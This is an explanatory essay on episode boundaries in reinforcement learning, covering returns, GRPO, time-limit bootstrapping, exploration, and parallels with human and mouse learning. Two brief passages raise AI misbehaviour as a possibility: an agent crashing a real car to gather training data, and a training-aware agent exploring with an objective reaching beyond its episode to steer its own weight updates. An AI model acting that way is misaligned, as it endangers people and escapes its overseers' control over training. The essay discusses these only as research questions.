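# Will episode boundaries in reinforcement learning become obsolete as agents learn continually?

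## What is an episode, and what would make its boundaries obsolete?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. In most experiments, the agent's experience is divided into episodes, each of which ends before the next starts afresh. A game of chess is an episode, and so is a simulated robot's attempt to cross a room before the simulator returns it to the door. The point where one episode ends and the next begins is the episode boundary. Much of the field's software, mathematics and scoring assumes these boundaries exist. A robot or software assistant that worked for years without a restart would not have them, or not in the same form. Researchers disagree about how much would have to change if agents learned continually, meaning for as long as they operate.

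In the Atari game Breakout, a paddle at the bottom of the screen bounces a ball into a wall of bricks. A program that learns to play it is the *agent*, and the game is its *environment*. At every time step the agent receives the *state* of the game, roughly what is on the screen, and chooses an *action*, which is to move left, move right or stay. The game then moves to a new state, and the agent receives a numerical *reward*. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu, 2025) uses a version in which the reward is +1 for breaking a brick and −1 for losing a life. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its *policy*. In modern systems a neural network computes the policy, and training changes the network's parameters, called its *weights*.

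Training does not aim at the next reward alone. It aims at the *return*, the sum of rewards over time, and here the two standard kinds of task part ways. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Continual Reinforcement Learning*, write them side by side. An episodic task has a horizon H, the largest number of steps an episode can last, and a policy is as good as the expected value of

r₀ + r₁ + r₂ + … + r_{H−1}

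where r₀ is the reward at the first step, r₁ at the next, and so on. In a continuing task the interaction never stops, so a plain sum could grow without limit. The usual remedy is a *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks each reward according to its distance:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ at 0.99, a brick broken 100 steps from now counts for about 0.37 of a brick broken now, and one broken 500 steps from now for less than 0.01. A steady reward of 1 per step comes to 100 in total instead of infinity. (Designers often discount in episodic tasks too, though the horizon already keeps the sum finite.)

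Breakout is episodic because the game resets and play starts again after the last life is lost. Running a power plant is a continuing task, because the morning's decisions still affect the boilers at noon and nobody can return the plant to an earlier state to try again. Wan and colleagues also count inventory management, content recommendation and portfolio management as continuing tasks. They consider the episodic form suitable when someone can reset the environment, the conditions for a reset are known beforehand, and rewards after the reset do not matter. Video games meet all three conditions, which helps to explain why so much is known about agents that play them. In *Towards Reinforcement Learning in the Continuing Setting*, Naik, Abbas and colleagues wrote that methods for continuing tasks were poorly understood in theory and in practice, and Wan and colleagues still described the area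 as underexplored in 2025.

### Four jobs of a boundary

The end of an episode is usually several events at once, and most confusion about whether boundaries can be removed comes from treating them as one. An episode boundary can serve up to four functions, though this division and its labels are not standard.

- **World reset**: the environment goes back into a starting state, which erases the effects of earlier actions. The broken bricks return.
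- **Return cutoff**: rewards after the boundary do not count towards actions before it. Points from the next game earn the agent no credit for how it played this one.
- **Memory clearing**: the agent's *context* is emptied out, the context being the text or internal running state that an agent carries along while its weights stay fixed.
- **Update point**: the weights change, often after a batch of finished episodes.

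World reset and return cutoff are the two that people most easily confuse. Wan and colleagues separated them in six Atari games, including Breakout. Each game still restarted after the last life, but they treated the restart as an ordinary step from one state to another and kept adding the next game's rewards to the same sum.

That can change which behaviour is best. Wan and colleagues give the example of a robot learning to walk. Suppose it receives an illustrative reward of 1 per step, with γ at 0.99, so that its future return is about 100. If a fall ends the episode and cuts off the return, the robot loses all of that by falling, and a cautious shuffle is the sensible gait. Now suppose the physics and the reset are the same, but rewards after the simulator stands the robot up again also count, minus a penalty of 10, the figure Wan and colleagues used for each reset of their simulated robots.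 A fall then reduces the return by about 10 instead of 100, and a faster gait with occasional falls may well be better.

The other jobs come apart as well, as four cases show.

| | World reset | Return cutoff | Memory clearing | Update point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atari game, standard training | Yes, after the last life | Yes | Yes, though often only a few frames are held | Depends on the algorithm; some update during play |
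| Robot that nobody resets | No | Usually none | No | None needed; it can update as it works |
| Language-model agent with saved notes | Often no: edited files stay edited | In training, usually at the end of a task | In part: the context goes, the notes stay | None in ordinary use; the weights are fixed |
| A person | No | None short of death | No | No obvious one |

The language-model row describes something like a coding assistant that writes itself notes at the end of one job and reads them at the start of the next. Its context is empty each morning, but a mistake it made on Monday can still change what it does on Tuesday. Sleep and forgetting might justify a mark somewhere in the bottom row, which describes the person, but that needs a separate argument.

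The task can change without an episode boundary in any of the four senses. In one of the simulations that Wan and colleagues ran, a robot arm has to reach a target. Every 50 steps the target jumps to a new place, but the arm stays where it is. Continual reinforcement learning, as Pan and colleagues survey it, is largely about agents that meet one task after another and must learn new skills without losing the old ones. Such an agent can play thousands of ordinary episodes within each task, so its success would be progress in continual learning but rather weak evidence about whether episodes are dispensable.

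### Ray's prediction

The claim that episode boundaries will disappear came up in an argument about *safe exploration*, the problem of letting an agent learn by trial and error when some errors are unacceptable. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, gives the example of a robot that works among people and should never injure anyone while it learns. This OpenAI paper introduced Safety Gym, a set of simulated control tasks for measuring progress on the problem. Ray and colleagues observed that researchers train most agents in simulation, where safety is a minor worry, and they expected a shift towards training in the real world. That worry already involves episodes implicitly, because resetting a simulator undoes a collision, whereas no reset can undo an injury to a person.

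Evan Hubinger, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed in his post "Exploring Safe Exploration" to define the safe exploration problem in terms of episodes, separating exploration within an episode from exploration across episodes. In a comment, Alex Ray, the first-listed author of the Safety Gym paper, disagreed with that separation. The exchange probably dates from January 2020. The post was out by 23 February, when MIRI's *February 2020 Newsletter* listed it as a clarification of an earlier post.

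Ray predicted, with low confidence, that episode boundaries are "weak and permeable" and will probably be obsolete at some point. Of his several reasons, he gave the one that was perhaps easiest to explain, which is that humans learn and are generally intelligent without episode boundaries. He concluded that Hubinger's two kinds of exploration would gradually merge as the boundaries faded.

This is a modest claim from a comment thread and shouldn't be treated as a worked-out theory. It has two parts. The first, that boundaries are permeable, is about the present, and the language-model row of the table supports it in one respect, since saved notes persist across a boundary that empties the context. The second, that boundaries will become obsolete, is a forecast with no date. The argument from humans, if it holds, shows that a general intelligence *can* do without boundaries, but engineers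 might keep them anyway because they are useful and take little effort to keep.

### When a boundary matters

To know whether episode boundaries have disappeared, we need a test that distinguishes a real boundary from a line in a log file. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) proposes one as part of a list of ten properties that an agent learning throughout a single lifetime should ideally combine. The test belongs to the first property, which requires that the agent receive no labels or signals telling it which task it faces, live one uninterrupted lifetime without resets, and keep learning throughout. None of these conditions implies the others. The paper calls its list opinionated, and the test is best read as a proposal about what should count as a boundary, since no experiment could establish it.

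By their test, a boundary is substantive only if the acting or learning system depends on its signal, or if the accompanying reset restores state, allows repeated sampling, or erases the consequences of earlier actions.

Dependence on the signal covers most of what happens inside the learner. Training code depends on the signal if it waits for "game over" before it finishes summing rewards, clears the agent's memory or updates the weights. The clause about resets concerns the world outside the learner. A reset can refill a resource or rescue a stuck agent. It also lets the learner start from the same position thousands of times and average the results, which the power plant's controller can never do.

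Either circumstance is enough, so deleting the "episode over" signal from the code does not delete the boundary. Meinert and colleagues describe an agent that uses up a resource, which an unannounced reset then replaces. The laws of that world have not changed, but they look inconsistent to the learner because the resource has returned for no visible reason. A hidden boundary may be worse for learning than an announced one.

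The test also identifies divisions that are not meaningful episode boundaries. Suppose the plant's engineers store each day's records in a separate file. If the controller receives no signal at midnight and nothing is reset, a year of operation produces 365 files but no episode boundaries that matter. Meinert and colleagues use very long episodes to make the same point, that calling a run an episode does not determine whether its boundary matters to the agent.

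An agent whose whole training run is a single episode can still be in a continuing task for practically all of its life. Wan and colleagues trained simulated robots for 3 million steps at a stretch, in some cases with no resets. If such a run is treated as one episode and γ is 0.99, the return cutoff leaves rewards after step 3 million out of every action's return. But with steady rewards, the missing part is less than 1 per cent of the return for an action 500 steps before the end, and smaller for earlier actions. The cutoff can therefore remove 1 per cent or more only within the last 500 steps, which are one six-thousandth of the run. A world reset or memory clearing at the end would come too late to help the agent learn anything during the run.

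So boundaries could fade without anyone abolishing them, if episodes became long compared with both how far ahead the return reaches and the time between useful restarts. This fits Ray's word "permeable" rather well. It also means a yes-or-no test will sometimes be too coarse. The assistant with its notes has a substantive boundary, because emptying its context changes how it behaves. But Meinert and colleagues allow learning to take place in memory as well as in weights, provided that new evidence can go on influencing later behaviour. The notes meet that condition, so learning crosses the boundary.

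### Gone from where?

"Obsolete" is ambiguous in a further way, because boundaries could disappear from one part of a system's life and stay in another.

Episode boundaries would disappear from deployment if agents in use ran continuously, with no resets or memory wipes. This would not change training. Meinert and colleagues describe the conventional practice as optimising a model first, then deploying it with its learned behaviour frozen. A cleaning robot could go through a million resets in a simulator and then clean the same house for years without a reset.

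Episode boundaries would be gone from training if agents learned without them, which can happen even when deployment stays episodic. Wan and colleagues describe a line of robotics research in which the robot alternates between practising a task and practising getting back to the starting position, so that nobody has to reset the scene by hand. After training, only the policy for the main, episodic task is used. There are also halfway cases, such as the house-cleaning robot Wan and colleagues imagine, which gets trapped by cables and asks someone to put it back on its charging dock. That is still a reset, but it is one of the agent's own actions, so the agent has to weigh what it loses by resetting against the reward it gains.

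Episode boundaries are already optional in the mathematics of reinforcement learning. The discounted sum of rewards has no horizon, so researchers can use the continuing formulation today, though it is less clear whether the discounted sum is the right thing to maximise for an agent that runs forever.

Episode boundaries may last longest in evaluation. Pan and colleagues report that researchers have traditionally scored a policy by its return per episode or its success rate, and that benchmarks for continual reinforcement learning keep those scores as their base measurement. An agent might learn from an unbroken stream and still be tested in episodes from time to time. *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Elelimy, Szepesvari and colleagues, 2025) proposes evaluating such agents with a different measure, a version of deviation regret adapted to the continual setting.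 Regret is a shortfall in reward compared with some alternative way of behaving. In the paper's experiments, current algorithms failed to learn continually, and the measure detected these failures.

Ray did not specify which of these he meant, but his inference about exploration narrows it down. Exploration across episodes happens during training, so the two kinds of exploration can merge only if training no longer has episode boundaries. An agent that merely runs without interruption after its weights are frozen would not support his inference.

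## How does episodic training separate learning within an episode from learning across episodes?

We can test Ray's inference by looking inside a training run. Language models are a good example because their training uses all four functions of a boundary and the arithmetic is short.

### One round of training

*DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper about a language model for solving mathematical problems, introduced an algorithm called *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO). An episode here is one attempt at one question. The state is the question plus everything the model has written so far, and each action adds a *token*, which is a word or part of a word. The episode ends when the answer does, and then the answer receives a score. In the version that *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes, a checking program gives a reward of 1 if the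 answer matches the correct one and 0 if it does not. (*DeepSeekMath* used a second neural network to do the scoring.)

One round of training goes like this:

1. The training program makes a copy of the current weights, holds it fixed, and draws a batch of questions at random.
2. The fixed copy answers each question several times. Each attempt is a *rollout*, a recorded run through the task, and it starts with only the question in its context. The attempts differ because the model picks each token at random, according to the probabilities it has computed.
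3. Every finished answer gets a reward.
4. The program turns the rewards into *advantages*, which measure how much better or worse an answer did than the other answers to the same question.
5. It changes the weights so that the tokens of above-average answers become more probable and those of below-average answers less probable.
6. The next round begins with the new weights, new questions and empty contexts.

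The advantage of answer i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose the model answers a question eight times and gets it right twice. The mean reward is 2/8, or 0.25, so each correct answer is 0.75 above the mean and each wrong one is 0.25 below it. Dividing these differences by the standard deviation, about 0.433, gives an advantage of +1.73 for a correct answer and −0.58 for a wrong one. The same calculation for other groups of eight shows how strongly an answer's advantage depends on the other answers in its group.

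| Correct answers out of 8 | Advantage of a correct answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

When all eight answers get the same score, their scores don't change the model's weights. This is a practical problem with hard questions. If a model gets a question right once in 100 attempts, a group of eight will contain no correct answer about 92 per cent of the time, and a group of 64 about 53 per cent. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 answers per question. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that GRPO often uses far more samples per question than related algorithms, because the advantage depends entirely on how an answer compares with the others in its group.

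To update the weights, the program computes the ratio of each token's probability under the new weights to its probability under the fixed copy. It multiplies each ratio by the advantage and adjusts the weights to raise the average of these products. To keep the change small, it ignores any gain from pushing a ratio beyond a narrow band around 1 and subtracts a penalty as the model drifts from a reference copy.

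Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, so a pointless detour in a correct solution gets +1.73, just as the decisive step does. *DeepSeekMath* also tests a finer version that scores each reasoning step. In that version, a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores for the steps from that point to the end of the answer. Both versions cut off the return at the end of the answer, so they include no later rewards.

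GRPO training on about 144,000 questions raised the *DeepSeekMath* model's score on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 46.8 to 51.7 per cent.

Suppose that in the third of the eight attempts, the model tries a substitution, finds that it leads nowhere, and changes course. This is *within-episode learning*. The weights have stayed fixed, and the discovery exists only as text in the context. The fourth attempt can't benefit from it, since its context holds only the question. The discovery can affect later attempts only through a change in the weights, which slightly shifts the model's probabilities in a direction that depends on how the whole answer scored against its group. This slower process is *across-episode learning*. The two are separate because the episode boundary empties the context, so only the weights carry over.

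### What the boundary supplies

Subtracting the group's mean is informative because all eight attempts began in the same place. If some attempts had faced easier questions than others, the differences in reward would mostly reflect the questions. Resetting the world is easy for a maths problem, because the program just sends the same text again. Researchers now use the same comparison for agents that act outside the conversation. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) applies it to models that call software tools while solving maths problems, and *DeepDiver* (2025) applies it to a model that searches the open web. An agent that edits files would need eight identical copies of the files. A negotiation with a real customer would be even harder to reset, because the customer's mood would have changed after the first attempt.

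The boundary also makes the return final. Once an answer has ended and received its reward, there is no future reward left to estimate. Episode boundaries also help keep the training data varied. Consecutive moments in one long run resemble each other. A robot that spends an hour in the kitchen produces an hour of kitchen data, and a network that updates on that data in order may get worse at everything else. Rollouts on randomly drawn questions are nearly independent of one another, even though the tokens within each rollout are not.

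All of this is convenient, but reinforcement learning has older methods that manage without it. *Temporal-difference learning* can update after every single step. The agent keeps a *value function* v, an estimate of the return it can expect from each state. After an action that brings reward r and leads to a new state s′, it moves its estimate for the old state towards the target

r + γv(s′)

Suppose a walking robot values its present state at 90. It takes a step, receives a reward of 1, and arrives in a state that it values at 95. With γ at 0.99, the target is 1 + 0.99 × 95, or about 95, so the estimate of 90 was too low. If the program closes a tenth of the gap, the new estimate is 90.5. The robot has learnt something before the walk has ended. Using one estimate to correct another is called *bootstrapping*. Its weakness is that if the estimate for the next state is wrong, so is the target.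 *Monte Carlo* methods avoid this by using the complete return, but they have to wait for the episode to end.

*Experience replay* is a similar substitute for shuffled data. The program stores past steps and trains on random samples of them. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) write in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* that this makes successive updates less correlated and prevents the rapid forgetting of rare experiences. The stored steps can come from one unbroken run as easily as from many short ones.

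So the value function and the replay buffer offer ways around the boundary, but GRPO does without the value function. Its predecessor, *proximal policy optimisation* (PPO), trains a value function alongside the policy. In language models that is usually a second network of about the same size, which takes a similar amount of memory and computation. The reward also tends to arrive only at the last token, which makes it hard to learn accurate values for the earlier tokens. *DeepSeekMath* gives both as reasons for using the group's average reward instead. But a value function can learn from states the agent passes through once, whereas a group average needs many fresh starts from the same state. In this respect, language model training has become more dependent on episodes since Ray made his prediction. Engineers made the change to save money and memory, though, and could reverse it if resets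 became more expensive than training a value function.

### Endings and time limits

A simulated robot's episode can stop because the robot has fallen over or because 300 steps have passed. The fall is an event in the robot's world, and if the task ends there, no further reward can follow. Experimenters usually add the time limit for convenience, so that they can start the robot from many different positions. A robot that was still walking well when it reached the limit would have gone on collecting rewards.

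Pardo and colleagues describe it as a common mistake to treat the two alike. The correct target for a temporal-difference update depends on which has happened:

- at a true ending, the target is r, because nothing comes afterwards;
- at every other step, including one where the time runs out, the target is r + γv(s′).

With a reward of 1 per step and γ at 0.99, steady walking is again worth 100. In the middle of an episode, the target is also 100, since 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100. But if the program treats the time limit at step 300 as a real ending, the target there is 1, even though the robot's posture may be exactly the same. If the robot has no information about the time, its value estimate averages these contradictory targets. If all its steps look alike, the estimate settles where v = 1 + 0.99 × (299/300) × v, at about 75. With a limit of 50 steps, it would be about 34.

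The distortion also changes as the robot improves. A clumsy robot usually falls long before the limit at step 300, while a competent one reaches it nearly every time. Pardo and colleagues saw standard PPO agents keep pace at first on several simulated walking tasks and then level off, which they attribute to the growing number of timeouts. Replay worsens the distortion because the buffer still holds steps from when timeouts were rarer. In a small gridworld, they found that larger replay buffers badly slowed learning when the program treated timeouts as endings. When it bootstrapped at the time limit instead, buffer size made almost no difference.

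The correction is called *partial-episode bootstrapping*. With it, an agent controlling Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, trained in episodes of only 200 steps but learnt to hop for at least a million, about two hours. In another, endless task, the agent had to push a cube to a target, and a new target appeared each time it succeeded. Training episodes lasted 50 steps, usually enough for one target. In tests of 1,000 steps, the corrected agent reached far more targets than standard PPO.

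Sometimes the time limit is part of the task, as in a timed race. The agent should then not bootstrap past the limit, but it needs to know how much time remains. Suppose a game has a safe square, where staying put earns nothing, and a trap. Jumping into the trap earns 1 point, but the agent loses 1 point for every step it spends there afterwards. The best plan is to jump at the last moment, but an agent without a clock can't learn it, and the best it can do is stay put. When Hopper had 300 steps and information about the time remaining, it learnt to hop efficiently and then throw itself forward just before the end, which covers the most ground in 300 steps but would work terribly for an hour-long walk.

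Pardo and colleagues compared all three treatments on the same grid with the same resets. The grid had a goal worth 50 in one corner and a goal worth 20 in the opposite corner, with a penalty of 1 per move and a limit of three steps. The standard agent always headed for the nearer goal, even when it couldn't arrive in time. The agent with a clock went to a goal if it could reach one in time and otherwise stayed put. The agent that bootstrapped at the limit headed for the more rewarding goal, however far away it was.

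Partial-episode bootstrapping is a second way to remove the return cutoff while still resetting the world. In their Atari experiments, Wan and colleagues counted the rewards that came after the restart. Partial-episode bootstrapping instead estimates the rewards that would have come without a restart, so the reset is not part of the task the agent learns. An agent can therefore learn an endless task from short episodes, but it needs a reliable estimate of future rewards at the point where each episode stops. Pardo and colleagues recommend varied starting states for this reason, since an agent that always begins in the same place may never explore the states it would meet later. All their experiments were in simulation, where starting states are easy to vary.

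GRPO has no value function to bootstrap from when an answer is cut off. *DeepSeekMath* capped answers at 1,024 tokens, and a checker that looks for a final answer would presumably score a promising solution as a failure if it hit the cap. Scoring it as a failure is reasonable if short answers are one of the designers' goals, but if the cap is there only to save computing time, it is the same mistake as with the walking robot.

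### Exploration inside and outside the return

The return cutoff also determines which experiments are worthwhile for the agent. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, distinguished two kinds of exploration in a comment on an earlier post by Hubinger, who credited him when adopting the distinction in the post that Ray answered. In *within-episode exploration*, the agent tries to find out during a single run which environment it is in, so that it can act accordingly. In *across-episode exploration*, the learning algorithm collects runs from many parts of the environment over the whole of training to find out where the reward is.

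Shah's example of learning within an episode was OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2. During training, its designers randomly varied the game's settings, including the health of a powerful monster called Roshan. The trained system would check how strong Roshan was in the current game. Nobody had to add an incentive for this, because the information helped it win that same game.

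In a hypothetical maze, an agent loses 1 point of reward for each step. The exit moves at random to the left or right corridor at the start of every episode, and choosing the wrong one wastes 20 steps. A map at the entrance shows the exit but takes 2 steps to read. Guessing wastes 10 steps on average, so reading the map improves the average return by 8, and training will strengthen the habit of reading it.

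The maze also contains a hatch, the same in every episode, which the agent has never opened. There is one chance in ten that it hides a shortcut saving 5 steps. Otherwise, trying it wastes 20. Within the current episode, opening the hatch loses 17.5 steps on average. But a shortcut would save 5 steps in every later episode as well, and over 1,000 episodes the expected saving is 500. Opening the hatch is a very good investment for the training run and a bad one for the episode, and the return counts only the episode. (If some rollout opens the hatch by chance and the shortcut exists, its higher return will reinforce the choice. What goes unrewarded is taking the risk before anyone knows.)

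Designers therefore add exploration from outside. The simplest way is to replace a fixed share of the agent's actions with random ones; Pardo and colleagues replaced 10 per cent in the gridworld replay experiment. For the cube-pushing task, they used an *entropy bonus*, a term in the training objective that rewards the policy for spreading its choices over several actions. A third method rewards the agent for reaching states that a prediction network predicts poorly. In GRPO, much of the exploration comes from the random choice of tokens. Without that randomness, the eight answers would be the same, all the advantages would be zero, and the model would learn nothing from the question.

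Hubinger thought the distinction mattered because exploration across episodes can conflict with doing well in the current one. He gave the example of an agent that crashes a real car to gather data about crashes.

### Could exploration across episodes arise by itself?

In the earlier post, Hubinger had suggested that exploration should ideally happen without any added incentive. An agent pursuing an objective, he argued, has a reason to gather data that training can use to make it better at pursuing that objective. Shah objected that this conflated exploration by the agent with exploration by the designer's algorithm. When a designer adds random actions or an entropy bonus, the algorithm explores without the agent considering the value of the information. He added that, by default, a policy has no influence on exploration across episodes.

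Hubinger accepted the distinction but said his point still held for exploration across episodes. He said he had mostly been thinking of *online learning*, in which the system keeps learning while in use and the two kinds of exploration are less distinct. Shah still disagreed, at least for episodic training, because the algorithm optimises reward within an episode and not across episodes. He allowed one exception, a planning algorithm that looked ahead over several episodes, which he thought would be strange to build. He expected to disagree about online learning too, but wanted to see a specific algorithm first.

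In the later post, Hubinger moved most of the way to Shah's position. He wrote that exploration within an episode comes naturally, while designers have to create incentives for exploration across episodes. In a footnote, he added that an agent aware of its own training process might still have an instrumental reason to explore across episodes. He called the question tricky and did not pursue it further.

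Shah seems to be right about what training rewards. In the maze, the update never credits opening the hatch with the savings in later episodes, so it doesn't systematically encourage trying hatches. Hubinger's caveat concerns what a trained system might do for its own reasons. To act that way, the system would need an objective that extends beyond the episode and some understanding of how its behaviour changes its weights. Cutting off the return at the end of the episode doesn't reward such an objective, but it doesn't rule it out. Shah asked for a worked example, but neither of them gave one.

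Ray predicted that episode boundaries would fade and the two kinds of exploration would merge. Hubinger largely agreed and said he had perhaps leaned on the distinction too heavily. His remaining worry was about exploration that serves the wrong goal. A second reply defended the distinction more firmly. It was almost certainly Shah's, since its writer explains why he made the separation and Hubinger had already answered for himself. He wrote that in every deep reinforcement learning algorithm he knew of, gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights, gives an incentive for some exploration and none for the rest. Episode boundaries happen to mark that division today, but without them one could still ask whether the *outer optimiser*, meaning the training algorithm, rewards a given piece of exploration. He proposed calling exploration "outer" if the training algorithm gives no incentive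 for it and, by implication, "inner" if it does.

This reply survives the removal of the boundary rather well. Put the agent in the maze for good, with no episodes, so that whenever it finds the exit it has to cross the maze again. Suppose it can remember what it found behind the hatch. Then the later savings count towards the return, and opening the hatch may become inner exploration, as Ray would expect. With a discount factor, though, they count only if they come soon enough. At γ = 0.99, spending 20 now to gain 100 later is worthwhile only if the gain arrives within about 160 steps. (An average-reward objective, which has no discount factor, would not impose that limit.)

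If the agent has no such memory, the discovery can help it later only by changing its weights. But standard value functions estimate the return from continuing to follow the present policy, so they leave out any benefit that depends on training changing that policy. Opening the hatch therefore remains outer exploration for this agent, even in a life without episode boundaries, and the designer still has to supply the incentive to open it.

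## Does human learning show that general intelligence needs no episodes?

Ray put his argument from humans in a single sentence. Written out in full, it has four steps:

1. Humans are generally intelligent.
2. Human lives have no episode boundaries.
3. So general intelligence is possible without episode boundaries.
4. So artificial agents will eventually do without them.

The third step follows from the first two, because one example is enough to show that something is possible, but the fourth doesn't follow from the third. People also become intelligent without electricity or backup copies, yet engineers don't plan to stop using them. To reach the fourth step, Ray must also assume that keeping episode boundaries will eventually have more drawbacks than removing them. That may be true for a robot in a kitchen, but it looks less likely for a maths problem, which is very easy to reset.

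*Continual (Never-Ending) Reinforcement Learning*, a McGill University course lecture, gives reasons for and against building agents that learn under the same constraints as humans. Such an agent would have a single stream of experience and too little memory to store all of it, and the world would keep changing while it computed. The lecture supports this approach on the grounds that intelligence developed in nature under these conditions, and that robotics, health care and energy management impose them anyway. It also cautions that designers might be handicapping themselves too much.

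Evolution could not restore a savannah to an earlier state so that the same child could try again. The lack of resets in human life is therefore no evidence for or against their usefulness.

People learn from remarkably little experience, which is one reason to study how they do it. The lecture's estimate of that experience is 640 muscle activations per second for 100 years, or about 2 trillion in total (the slide gives 20 trillion, apparently by mistake). But this figure doesn't show that the lack of episodes makes people learn efficiently.

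### Do people have no boundaries?

The second step looks obvious until we check it against the four jobs of a boundary.

Nobody resets the world for a person, and a burnt dinner stays burnt. But people go to some trouble to create situations they can repeat. A tennis player serves from a basket of balls, a pianist plays the same four bars twenty times, and a school hands out last year's exam for practice. By Meinert and colleagues' test, such repeated sampling can make a boundary substantive. These resets are only approximate, because the bars are the same but the fingers are more tired. The pianist also remembers the third attempt during the fourth, which a language model in GRPO training can't do. (Meta-reinforcement learning trains agents to use memory in this way.)

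A toddler learns to talk with little of this, so the third step still holds. But adults who want to become very good at something often spend time or money on resets, which is evidence against Ray on the missing engineering premise.

His argument is strongest on return cutoff, because a person's actions can keep having consequences for them until they die. The points from one tennis match don't carry over to the next, but a sprained ankle does, so a sensible player takes care of the ankle.

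Psychologists have found something in people that resembles the memory clearing at an episode boundary. In the standard experiment, people watch a video and press a button whenever they think one meaningful activity has ended and another has begun. *PTSD is associated with impaired event processing and memory for everyday events* gives the example of a film of someone washing up, where viewers are likely to press the button each time a clean dish goes on the towel. Viewers largely agree on where the boundaries are, even though nobody tells them. People whose boundaries match the group's also remember the film better, even after allowing for other cognitive abilities. According to *The effect of spatial boundaries on memory in a virtual environment*, viewers still placed their boundaries consistently when Speer and colleagues tested them again a year later.

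According to event segmentation theory, which the psychologist Jeffrey Zacks and his colleagues developed, the brain keeps a working model of the current event and uses it to predict what will happen next. When the predictions become bad enough, the person experiences a boundary. *Organisation of event files* describes the brain as flushing or updating the model at this point, which seems much like emptying an agent's context.

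Boundaries only partly clear people's memory, though. *Knock, knock* found that passing through a doorway in a first-person environment weakened the short-lived links people form between something they perceive and their response to it, but didn't eliminate them. Boundaries can even help memory, and *How the brain segments experience* cites evidence that people remember information near a boundary particularly well.

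People may also fill in gaps when an event ends. *How does it end?* reports an experiment in which 137 participants watched videos of long activities, such as cleaning a room, with segments missing. Each participant saw some videos with event boundaries and some without, and only some participants saw how the whole activity ended. The researchers expected boundaries and endings to make people more likely to "remember" segments they had never seen. According to the paper's subtitle, endings do lead to this kind of completion. An agent whose context has just been emptied cannot do the same, because it no longer has the incomplete record to fill in.

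The boundaries also vary in strength. *Episodes, events, and models* explains that some are sharp and others fuzzy, and small events sit inside larger ones, whereas a simulator's "game over" signal is either on or off. Most importantly, people produce these boundaries themselves. The second step should therefore be that nobody imposes episode boundaries on people, but their minds mark boundaries that affect what they remember. Ray's description of the boundaries in machine learning as "weak and permeable" fits the human ones very well, so on this evidence humans are a better example of permeable boundaries than of absent ones.

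The remaining job of an episode is to provide an update point, and the obvious candidate in people is sleep. Many neuroscientists think that the sleeping brain strengthens and reorganises the day's memories, partly by replaying them. A night would then resemble the pause in which a training program updates the weights on a batch of rollouts. But a child who touches a hot stove doesn't need a night's sleep to learn from it. Sleep also doesn't reset the child's surroundings or erase the memory of the stove, so at most it gives people an update point without the rest of an episode.

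### Trials and the time between them

Psychologists who study animal learning have their own unit of experience, the *trial*. In a typical trial, an animal gets a signal, called a cue, and then a reward. In most models, the animal learns a little from each trial, so more trials in an hour should mean more learning.

Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, tested this on thirsty mice. Each mouse heard a quarter-second tone and received a drop of sugar water about a second later. The researchers judged that a mouse had learnt the connection once it reliably licked at the tone, before the sugar water came. They trained two groups of 19 mice for about an hour a day. One group had 60 seconds between trials, which allowed 50 trials a day, and the other had 600 seconds, which allowed six.

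The first group needed 94 trials on average, excluding two mice that never learnt, and the second needed 8.8. Removing nine-tenths of the trials had not slowed learning. Results from groups with other gaps add detail to this pattern, which is clearest when we multiply the gap by the number of trials.

| Gap between trials | Trials needed to learn | Gap × trials |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 176 | 88 minutes |
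| 60 seconds | 94 | 94 minutes |
| 300 seconds | 16.7 | 84 minutes |
| 600 seconds | 8.8 | 88 minutes |
| 3,600 seconds | 3.6 | 216 minutes |

The mice took about an hour and a half to learn across a twentyfold range of gaps between trials, regardless of how many trials they had in that time. The rule failed at a gap of an hour, where it predicted learning within 1.3 trials.

Burke and colleagues tested whether sleep explained this, since a mouse that gets six trials a day also gets more nights per trial. They gave another group six trials a day with only 60 seconds between them. By trials 36 to 40, these mice were licking 0.9 times a second at the tone, against 3.7 for the mice with 600-second gaps, although both groups had had the same number of nights. Leaving mice in the apparatus for another 55 minutes after their six trials didn't eliminate the difference either, so the long gaps had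 to come between the rewards.

The researchers then tested whether the gap that matters is between rewards or between tones. They kept the tones 60 seconds apart but rewarded only half of them. The mice learnt after 45 rewards instead of 94. They had heard about as many tones as before, 87 on average, so withholding half the rewards barely changed how long they took to learn.

An explanation already existed. Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, had proposed that animals learn by looking backwards. When a reward arrives, the animal in effect checks which cue came before it, and then converts the answer into a prediction using Bayes' rule:

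P(reward | cue) = P(cue | reward) × P(reward) / P(cue)

The first term on the right is the fraction of rewards that follow the cue, so it can change only when a reward arrives. The other two are overall rates, which the animal updates all the time. For the product to make sense, all three terms should describe the same stretch of the past, say the last hour. If only six rewards arrive in that hour, each must shift the estimate ten times as far as it would if there were sixty. Learning per reward is then proportional to the time between rewards, as in the table.

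One of the eleven tests that Jeong and colleagues ran had no clear trials. The tone sounded at unpredictable moments, and sugar always followed three seconds after it stopped, so a second tone sometimes came before the first one's reward. They measured dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain. The leading theory is that dopamine carries the temporal-difference error, which is how far the current estimate is from its target. In the temporal-difference models they considered, the second tone starts a new trial, as if the first reward had failed to arrive, so the models predict a dip in dopamine. Dopamine rose instead, though less than after an isolated tone.

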